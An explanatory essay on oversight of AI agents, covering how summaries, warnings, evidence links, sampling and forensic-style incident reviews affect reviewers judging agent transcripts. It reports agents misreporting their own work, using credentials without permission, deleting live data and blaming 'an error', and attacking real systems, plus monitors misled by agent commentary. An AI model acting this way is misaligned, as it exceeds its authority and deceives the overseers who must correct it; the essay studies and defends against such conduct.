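Reviewers with thousands of runs to check will keep using summaries, so the practical task is to limit the harm from bad ones. A company can warn readers about errors, change when the summary appears, link its statements to the log, or check it against another source. These safeguards address different errors. For example, a warning might lead a reader to doubt a false cause given in the summary, but it can't alert them to a password the summary omitted.

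### Warnings and labels

Memory researchers have often tested warnings given after the misinformation and just before the memory test. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 papers on such warnings. In experiments that compared a warning with no warning, misled participants remembered the original details correctly 51.5% of the time without a warning and 63.3% with one. Participants who had not been misled scored 74.7% without a warning and 71.4% with one, so the warning cut the gap between the groups from about 23 points to 8. The warning may also have made people doubt some accurate memories, but the three-point drop among participants who had not been misled was not statistically significant.

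Higham (2017) points out that the average includes some experiments in which warnings eliminated the effect and others in which a robust effect remained. Many of the warnings were also more informative than any an overseer could receive, because the experimenters had planted the errors and could tell participants that some details were definitely wrong, or even which ones. Warnings that mentioned only a possible error did not do significantly worse, but few studies used them.

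Warnings worked best in three studies where participants were told why the misinformation was there, and no significant misinformation effect remained. A company could try something similar with self-reports, for example by telling reviewers that the agent wrote the text about its own work and that such reports often claim more success than any check confirmed. Warnings may also reduce overconfidence, which can keep reviewers from opening the log. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024), participants who received the instructions were less misled, and less overconfident when they felt surest.

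General labels have a much poorer record. In the crash experiment that Khusainov reported, readers who believed that an AI had written the summary were misled about as often as those who believed a person had. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the disclaimer "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The first experiment had 603 participants, most of whom read a one-sided AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics. The disclaimer did not significantly change the article's influence on their reasoning. A longer passage on why AI text can be wrong lowered their general trust in AI, but not their reliance on the article. In a second experiment, correcting the article's misinformation did reduce its influence.

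*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar result among 2,610 people who used an AI prone to flattery and agreement. The more explicit warning labels made the AI seem less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

The results may differ because the memory warnings cast doubt on a particular text, and participants could rely on their own memory of the event instead. A label that appears on every summary gives a reviewer no reason to doubt any particular sentence. Asking readers to look for errors may work better. Doing so largely removed the harm in the police-report experiment by Spearing and colleagues.

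Labels can also distort judgment. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims accompanying those images, but made people more receptive to false claims with unlabelled images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled ones. If a company put warnings only on the summaries it considered doubtful, reviewers might trust the rest too much.

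### Judging before reading the summary

Asking reviewers to form a view before they see the summary is meant to reduce anchoring and automation bias. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with 278 adults in the United States. Participants rated four products after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or customer reviews, and once more after reading the other. The researchers varied whether the summaries and reviews were positive or negative.

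The AI summary changed participants' opinions more when they read it before the product reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summary had swayed them. This suggests showing overseers the transcript before its summary. Overseers who start with the summary may still revise their opinion after reading the transcript, since the product reviews could shift opinions that the summary had formed. But this may not hold for a 400-step action log, which is much harder to absorb than a few product reviews.

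Two older studies had people record their own answer first. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the tool's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that had them decide first. In this study of 199 participants, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with designs that simply showed the AI's explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

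The main drawback of deciding first, as the radiologists' result shows, is that people become less likely to switch to the machine's answer when it is right. They also become less likely to switch when their own answer is right, which improves accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, if switching falls by the same amount in both cases, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the person is right in more than half of the disagreements.

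Asking for a judgment before showing the summary suits narrow questions. A reviewer who has read step 210 and the user's messages is well placed to judge whether anyone gave the agent the credential but, without a summary, has no good way to guess whether something else went wrong in the other 399 steps. A review tool could use fixed rules to pick out logins, deletions and messages to outsiders, show the reviewer those raw steps, and ask whether the agent had permission for them before displaying the summary. This would take a few extra minutes per run. The rules would also steer the reviewer's attention, but anyone could inspect them.

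### Linking claims to the log

Links from a summary to the log make unsupported claims easier to catch and show the reader where each fact came from. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking every claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. For example, the claim "All tests pass" would be marked if the agent had never run the tests.

A link to evidence is useful only if the evidence supports the claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that ran a code checker and kept only one line of its output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", but the line shows only that the check ran, and a later check found an error. In another session, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally.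 It hung on the user's next attempt. The researchers suggest that the report should have given the result of the limited test and said that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

They also propose that when an agent claims to have completed a task, the reviewer should ask which required outcome it established and under what conditions. For a test result, the reviewer should ask whether it came from the version the agent delivered.

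Links also fail if they lead back to the agent's own words. *ATOBench* (2026), a test of agents that look for security weaknesses, has a useful rule that its model judges can count a claim in the agent's report as supported only if something outside the report confirms it. The report itself proves only that the agent made the claim.

Reports that claim success deserve the most attention, and a reviewer short of time would do well to start with them. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, all nine reports that the record contradicted had claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion were contradicted. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of contradiction among them could still be as high as 13%.

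Two systems from 2026 go further and organise the whole transcript around evidence. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that regroups a transcript before a monitoring model reads it. The program, which uses no language model, splits the transcript into units, such as a tool call with its result, then joins each user demand to the actions and response that followed. Every unit keeps its identifier and its place in the original. The monitoring model then lists the decisions the user should verify and cites the units that support each one.

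The researchers tested eight models, partly on 100 real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. The models saw only what came before the objection. Three measures scored whether the model monitoring the agent found the decision and the evidence for it. Regrouping the transcript improved most scores, but none rose above 0.61 out of 1. People helped check the correct answers, but the scores measure only the models' performance, so they can't show whether regrouping would help a human overseer catch more.

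*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source package, developed mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, that turns a long run into a timeline. Ordinary software extracts recorded data, such as handoff summaries, messages from human operators and the token count at each turn. Models then label the agent's activities using categories that analysts define in advance. A reviewer can trace any label back to the turns it describes.

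They demonstrate it on a run in which an agent and 79 sub-agents had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. The timeline showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to develop hypotheses, which a reader might not have guessed from the finished paper. One of the package's built-in labels describes each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did. A demonstration on one run also can't show whether reviewers judge better with the timeline than without it.

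Limited evidence from people suggests that links alone are not enough, since participants who checked a web agent's answers using linked citations still missed almost half of the wrong ones. A strict rule about evidence also produces false alarms. FaithDetector, the checker from the study of work reports, rejected a claim that an installation had created a file because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

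Linking claims to evidence does not prevent omissions and could make them worse. An agent that is penalized for unsupported claims but not for omissions has a reason to write less. The study of work reports therefore recommends that evaluators compare overstated, faithful and overcautious reports of the same work, and score the faithful one highest.

### A second summary

A summary by a second model can catch what an agent leaves out of its own report. The second model should probably see only the user's messages and the action log, not the agent's commentary, because commentary about a simulation was enough to mislead Anthropic's monitor. It should also come from a different model family than the agent, to reduce the risk of leniency.

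The two models should work separately. In *ATOBench*, two judges review the same material separately, and neither can revise its verdict after seeing the other's. Another model, which doesn't see the score, checks whether the cited excerpts support each judge's claims, and a further model settles serious disagreements. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, sends the run to a person if the judges reach materially different conclusions, their confidence is too low, or the evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. The person receives the disputed steps, the state of the system before and after them, and the reason for the disagreement.

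Two independent lists of events can also indicate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If one summary lists *a* important events, the other lists *b*, and *m* events appear in both, then

estimated total = *ab* ÷ *m*

Suppose one summary of the migration lists 12 events, the other lists 10, and 8 appear in both. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15. The two summaries list 14 different events between them, so they have probably missed about one. But the formula assumes that the models miss events independently. If neither model ever mentions credentials, the lists will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate will be too low. Pilditch and colleagues similarly argue that agreement between models on labels can show that a judgment is reliable but not that it is correct.

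Two summaries also take longer to read than one, and most of the differences between them will be trivial. A review tool could show only disagreements about whether an event happened, who caused it, or whether the agent had permission. No published experiment appears to have tested whether seeing such disagreements improves a reviewer's verdict.

### Reading a random sample in full

The only way to find out what every summary omits is for people to read some transcripts from beginning to end. If a share *r* of summaries omit something important, the chance of finding no such omission in *n* random transcripts is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

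*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 transcripts the result is 4.9%, so a company that checked 60 and found nothing wrong could still have bad summaries for about one run in twenty. The last column of the table gives the equivalent limit if the readers find one omission.

| Transcripts read in full | Upper limit if readers find no omissions | Upper limit if readers find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
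| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

At twenty minutes each, reading 60 transcripts takes 20 hours and reading 300 takes 100 hours. The limits assume that readers notice every omission. If they notice only four in five, the limit after 60 clean transcripts rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

Rare misconduct is a bigger problem. If 2% of runs contain misconduct, a random sample of 60 will include about one such run on average, with a 30% chance of including none. Finding no omissions in that sample is therefore almost no evidence of how often summaries omit misconduct when it occurs. To find 60 transcripts with misconduct, a company would have to read about 3,000, which would take about 1,000 hours.

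It takes less work to plant misconduct in 60 test runs and check whether the summaries include it. If all 60 summaries do, the company can be 95% confident that its summaries omit that type of misconduct less than 5% of the time, provided the planted cases resemble real ones. The test can't reveal a type of misconduct that nobody thought to plant, so the company still needs the random sample.

Software should choose the sample of runs after the model has written the summaries, so that neither the model nor the reviewer can influence the choice. The reviewer should list the important events in each transcript before opening its summary, to avoid being steered by it.

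### A summary page for the migration

These safeguards could fit on one page that the engineer sees before accepting the database migration. The example is invented, including the step numbers below.

| Heading | Entry | Steps to open |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The agent used a production password from a configuration file. A search of the user's messages found no permission. | 210 |
| Deletions | The agent's command deleted a table of live data. | 230 |
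| Repairs | The agent restored the table from a backup. No command compared it with the original. | 236 |
| Tests | The tests passed, then the agent changed the connection settings. No tests ran afterwards. | 310, 330 |
| Data check | No command compared the old database with the new one. | None |
| Outside contact | A search of the tool calls found none. | None |

The page has the same headings for every run, so the credential gets a line even if the agent didn't mention it. Ordinary software should find the logins, deletions and outside contacts in the action log, and a model can then describe them. The page should show which entries came from the software and which are a model's judgment. Any entry of "None" should always include what the search covered, because a search of the tool calls could miss a connection made by a script the agent ran.

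The page must not call the migration complete or safe, give it a severity score, or put a green check mark beside anything that no action verified. It should not say that the agent made an honest mistake or that the server caused the loss, since either explanation could lead reviewers to make up their minds before they see the evidence. It should also leave open whether the agent had permission. The search found no message granting it, but the engineer may know of an agreement that isn't in the transcript.

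The reviewer must open the log if the agent used a credential or deleted data without recorded permission, if the decision depends on a claim that no action verified, if two summaries disagree about an important event, or if part of the log is missing. For a run in the random sample, the reviewer must read the full log before seeing the page. If these rules required opening the log for nearly every run, reviewers would probably start clicking through without reading. The company could then narrow the rules, for example to live systems and to data that the agent did not create.

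In the migration case, the engineer would read the user's instructions and steps 200 to 240, about a tenth of the transcript. They would record whether anyone had given the agent the password and whether it had permission to delete the table. They would also ask for a comparison of the databases and a new test run before accepting the work. The page would show the agent's own message, "migration complete, one table restored after an error", only after the engineer had done all this.

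## How can an incident review be designed to limit distortion?

A routine check has to take minutes, but after a serious incident an organisation can have several people read one transcript closely. These reviewers depend much less on summaries, but they have usually already heard how the run ended, and often an explanation of why. Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they know who the suspect is before they look at the evidence, and some researchers recommend controlling the order in which examiners receive information.

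### Evidence first, context later

The method began in DNA analysis. Krane and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed that analysts interpret the crime scene sample and record their findings before seeing the suspect's profile. Otherwise an analyst may read the suspect's profile into an ambiguous sample. Analysts could still change their minds after seeing the profile, as long as they recorded the change.

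Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a record makes a biased change visible without preventing it. In their version, called linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in each initial judgment. They can easily justify revising a tentative judgment. If they want to revise a confident one, the laboratory can ask another examiner to look at the evidence without knowing the first examiner's view, or can forbid the change. The laboratory can also cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

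In the migration case, a reviewer might write, after reading as far as step 210, that they are certain nobody gave the agent this credential but unsure whether the agent realised this. After reading the agent's explanation, the reviewer might be tempted to decide that permission was implied. Under these rules, a colleague who had not read the explanation would have to examine step 210 before the reviewer could change the record.

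Dror and Kukucka later expanded the method to cover any kind of forensic work. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) explains that examiners using the expanded version consider how strongly each piece of information could bias them, how objective it is, and how relevant it is to their task. They start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. On the paper's five-point scales, a crime-scene sample scores 1 for biasing power, while the ranked matches from a fingerprint database score 4. Another examiner's conclusion about the same material also scores 4 for biasing power, and it scores 5 for irrelevance.

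By these criteria, an incident reviewer would start with the user's instructions and the action log, then read the agent's reasoning and closing message. A machine summary with a severity score should come last because, like the database ranking, it reflects software's assessment of what matters.

### Is there evidence that the order helps?

Researchers have much better evidence of the problem than of the remedy. A systematic review of 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines found evidence of confirmation bias, according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with possible matches from a search. They thought a face looked more like the perpetrator's when they believed the software had scored it as similar, even though the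 scores were random.

Experiments like this suggest that examiners would make fewer mistakes if they saw such scores last, but they don't measure how much the whole procedure improves real casework. Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the discussion had so far been conceptual and that laboratories had to work out the practice for themselves. According to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI moved towards a linear approach partly because of its mistaken fingerprint match in the Madrid bombing case, but that doesn't show how many errors the change prevented.

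Withholding information can also damage an investigation. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, discuss the autopsy of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the video of the restraint beforehand. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are an essential starting point and that nobody should hide them from the pathologist. Hiding the user's instructions would be the equivalent mistake in the migration case, because a reviewer needs them to judge whether the agent had permission.

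Freeman and Strömmer suggest adding counterfactual questions, such as how likely Floyd would have been to die suddenly without the restraint. They also imagine the same events with different people to expose assumptions about race or the police. A reviewer could ask whether the table would have survived if the agent had never used the password, and whether they would judge a human contractor differently for running the same commands. These questions are useful, but Freeman and Strömmer treat competing explanations as adding up to 100%, which doesn't work when causes combine. An unclear instruction and a reckless agent could both have contributed to the loss.

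Experts may also disagree about which evidence is least biasing. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would watch the recording first and then read the transcript. Those who preferred the recording called it the original and most accurate evidence, while some of the others feared that the child's visible emotion would sway them. An agent's reasoning poses the same problem, because it is original evidence but can also be persuasive. Reading the action log first avoids the worst of the reasoning's influence, but a team should agree on the order before anyone opens the file.

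### Reducing hindsight bias

Controlling the order doesn't help reviewers who already know the outcome. The best-known remedy is to have them explain how things could have turned out differently. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and then estimated the probabilities they would have given without knowing it. Hindsight bias appeared in 58% of this group, but in only 41% of another group who first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct.

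The exercise helped, but two in five still showed the bias. Asking for more reasons could make it worse, since Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who tried to list ten ways an event could have turned out otherwise showed more hindsight bias than those who listed two, probably because struggling to reach ten made the alternatives seem far-fetched. Roese and Vohs (2012) conclude that considering other causes of the same outcome can also reduce the bias. An incident reviewer could therefore write down one other way the run might have ended and one other possible cause of the loss.

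Telling people about the bias does much less. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) described a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of the people who decided in advance thought the precaution worthwhile, but 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened judged the city negligent for not taking it. A further group read an instruction that warned them about hindsight and told them to think of other possible outcomes, but it made no significant difference. They didn't have to write anything down, which may be why the instruction worked less well than the neuropsychologists' exercise.

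The gap between 24% and 57% is also the best argument for hiding the outcome from some reviewers. It may overstate the benefit, because deciding whether to buy a precaution is not quite the same task as judging negligence. Even so, reviewers who don't know the outcome can't be biased by it, so they don't have to resist its influence.

### A review of the migration

Suppose the database migration had the worse ending, in which the company lost about 400 orders. The review below follows seven steps. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence, and some steps have more support than others.

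| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Preserve the transcripts and the model | Experience from recent AI incidents |
| Build a timeline from the action log | Inference from the errors in agents' reports |
| Judge each decision without the outcome | Experiments on hindsight and outcome bias, none with agent transcripts |
| Read the agent's account as a claim to test | Tests on AI models, and inference from forensic science |
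| Have a second team repeat the judgments | Experiments with forensic examiners |
| Replay the run | Use in recent AI incidents |
| Keep facts and interpretation apart | Inference from experiments on corrections |

The engineer first stops the agent, then saves the transcript, any handoff summaries, the backup and a copy of the server, and asks the developer to keep the same version of the model available. These steps need to happen quickly. AISI, for example, ended its test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. In the Hugging Face case, Wijk and colleagues received no times for individual actions, so they had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

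The reviewers also need to know whether the record is complete. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity. The migration team could likewise draw random changes from the database's own records and look for the commands that made them. A change with no matching command would mean that part of the transcript was missing or altered, or that something else had changed the database.

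Next, someone uses ordinary software to build a timeline from the action log. It should show what text the agent had in its working memory at each decision, and include the 29 configuration files that yielded nothing useful and the rehearsal on a test copy. Roese and Vohs warn that new ways of visualising data may increase hindsight bias, and a timeline showing only the steps that led from the password to the lost orders could do that.

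A reviewer from another department, who has not heard about the lost orders, then reads the record up to step 210. They write down whether the agent had permission to use the password, how likely the agent is to delete live data if it continues, and how confident they are. They do the same at the deletion. Being asked about step 210 suggests that something went wrong, so the team should mix in similar decisions from several uneventful migrations. Choosing steps by fixed rules, such as taking every login and deletion, would stop the organisers from picking only the ones that look bad in hindsight.

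The reviewer reads the agent's reasoning and closing message only after that. Anthropic found that what Claude Mythos 5 said about its situation depended heavily on when and how the researchers asked. They paused copies of the incident transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to uploading a malicious package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. In another test, presenting the question as a private note raised the rate of such answers from 13% to 27%.

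If a reviewer asks an agent only once why it did something, the answer may reflect how and when the question was asked as much as it reflects the agent. It is better to ask at several points, in several wordings, and then look for evidence in the log. When the migration agent writes that it restored a table "after an error", the reviewer should search the log for that error before accepting the explanation. The log shows no fault before the deletion, only the agent's own command.

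A second team reviews the same record without seeing the first team's conclusions. In the Madrid case, the FBI examiners who checked the fingerprint match knew that a colleague had already made it, so their agreement added little. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend that the person verifying a judgment should not know what it was. The two migration teams should compare their answers only after both have written them down, and the report should include any disagreement that remains.

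Replaying the run can then test both teams' explanations. In the invented replays described earlier, the agent used the password in 70 runs, and 12 of those (17%) ended in a deletion. The true rate is probably between 10% and 28%. Suppose the reviewer who did not know the outcome had put the risk at 10%, and a colleague who knew it had said 40%. The replays would suggest that hindsight had led the colleague to overestimate the risk. They would not establish what the engineer should have foreseen, because the engineer had no replays to consult. The reviewer's 10% is more useful for judging that, though estimates from several such reviewers would be better than one.

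Changing one fact in a replay can test a proposed explanation. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often, which suggests that it had attacked partly because it assumed it had permission. Adding signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be, but did not significantly change its actions. Replays can also show that a model behaved well by luck. An internal Anthropic model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but in most replays it carried on. As with AISI's incident, these results depend on where the replay starts and how realistic it is.

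### What outside reviewers can see

A second team from the same company may still share the company's interest in a lenient finding. Outside reviewers are more independent, but they depend on the company for access. METR asks for access to the transcripts and models, and for interviews with staff. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

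The Hugging Face investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. These did not cover how effective the company's safeguards were or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report contained more than a hundred. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement helps readers, who cannot otherwise tell whether an omission matters.

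The choice of transcripts also mattered. At first the investigators had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will make the attack look more widespread than it was. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit.

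The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how those researchers saw the agents' behaviour. This probably saved time, but it also exposed the investigators to the company's interpretation while they were forming their own. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, which helped keep the two accounts separate. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledged that they had feared discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

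Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its account of that run. AISI said in August that it planned to have METR review its incident, but the two were still working out the scope.

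Companies could agree on outside reviewers' access before an incident happens. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. A standing agreement for similar access could also require a company to keep an incident's transcripts and models available and let the outside team choose which transcripts to read. Without such an agreement, negotiating access may take up the days when the evidence is freshest.

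### A first report against the clock

Legal deadlines make it harder to follow these steps in order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Both laws are aimed at serious incidents involving frontier models, so they would not cover the database migration, but a company could set itself a similar deadline.

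Seventy-two hours is plenty of time to read a 400-step transcript, but far too little for an incident like the Hugging Face attack. If its 1,300 transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, reading them would have taken about 65,000 hours, or some 900 people reading day and night for three days. A developer in that position will have to rely on machine summaries for its first report. That report may keep influencing readers even after it is corrected, as the experiments on continued influence suggest.

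Anthropic attributes the overstated claims about Claude's beliefs in its July report partly to its wish to disclose the incidents promptly. It could have reported just as quickly that the models' reasoning described the internet as a simulation, and that nobody had yet tested whether they acted on that belief. That wording would not have needed correcting in September.

California's law allows such restraint. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to explain the cause or the model's intentions, and the developer may file an amended report when it learns more. Deadlines are therefore a reason to use machine-written accounts of events, which people can check against the log, but developers don't have to adopt a machine's explanation to meet them.

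A first report should have "provisional" and a version number in its title, along with a date for the next version. It should state which transcripts the search covered, which model searched them, and how many a person read. Each finding should include how it was established. The first and corrected versions of the migration report might look like this.

| Subject | First version, after 72 hours | Corrected version, after three weeks |
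|---|---|---|
| Deleted table | The agent's command at step 230 deleted it. Two people read the log. | No change |
| Lost orders | About 400, counted by a model. Nobody has checked the figure. | 397, from the payment records |
| Permission | A search of the user's messages found none. | Two people read all the instructions and found none. |
| The agent's explanation | It reported "an error". Nobody has tested this. | The log shows no error before the agent's command. |
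| Cause | Not yet established | Interpretation: the agent put finishing the task ahead of checking its permissions. It used the password in 70 of 100 replays. |

The corrected version should show the old wording beside the new and give the reason for each change. Where the first version suggested a wrong cause, the correction should supply a better-supported one if the evidence allows. The company should send the correction to everyone who received the first version and reopen any decision that relied on that version. If managers had already disciplined the engineer or approved the agent for use on other databases, someone who took no part in those decisions should review them.
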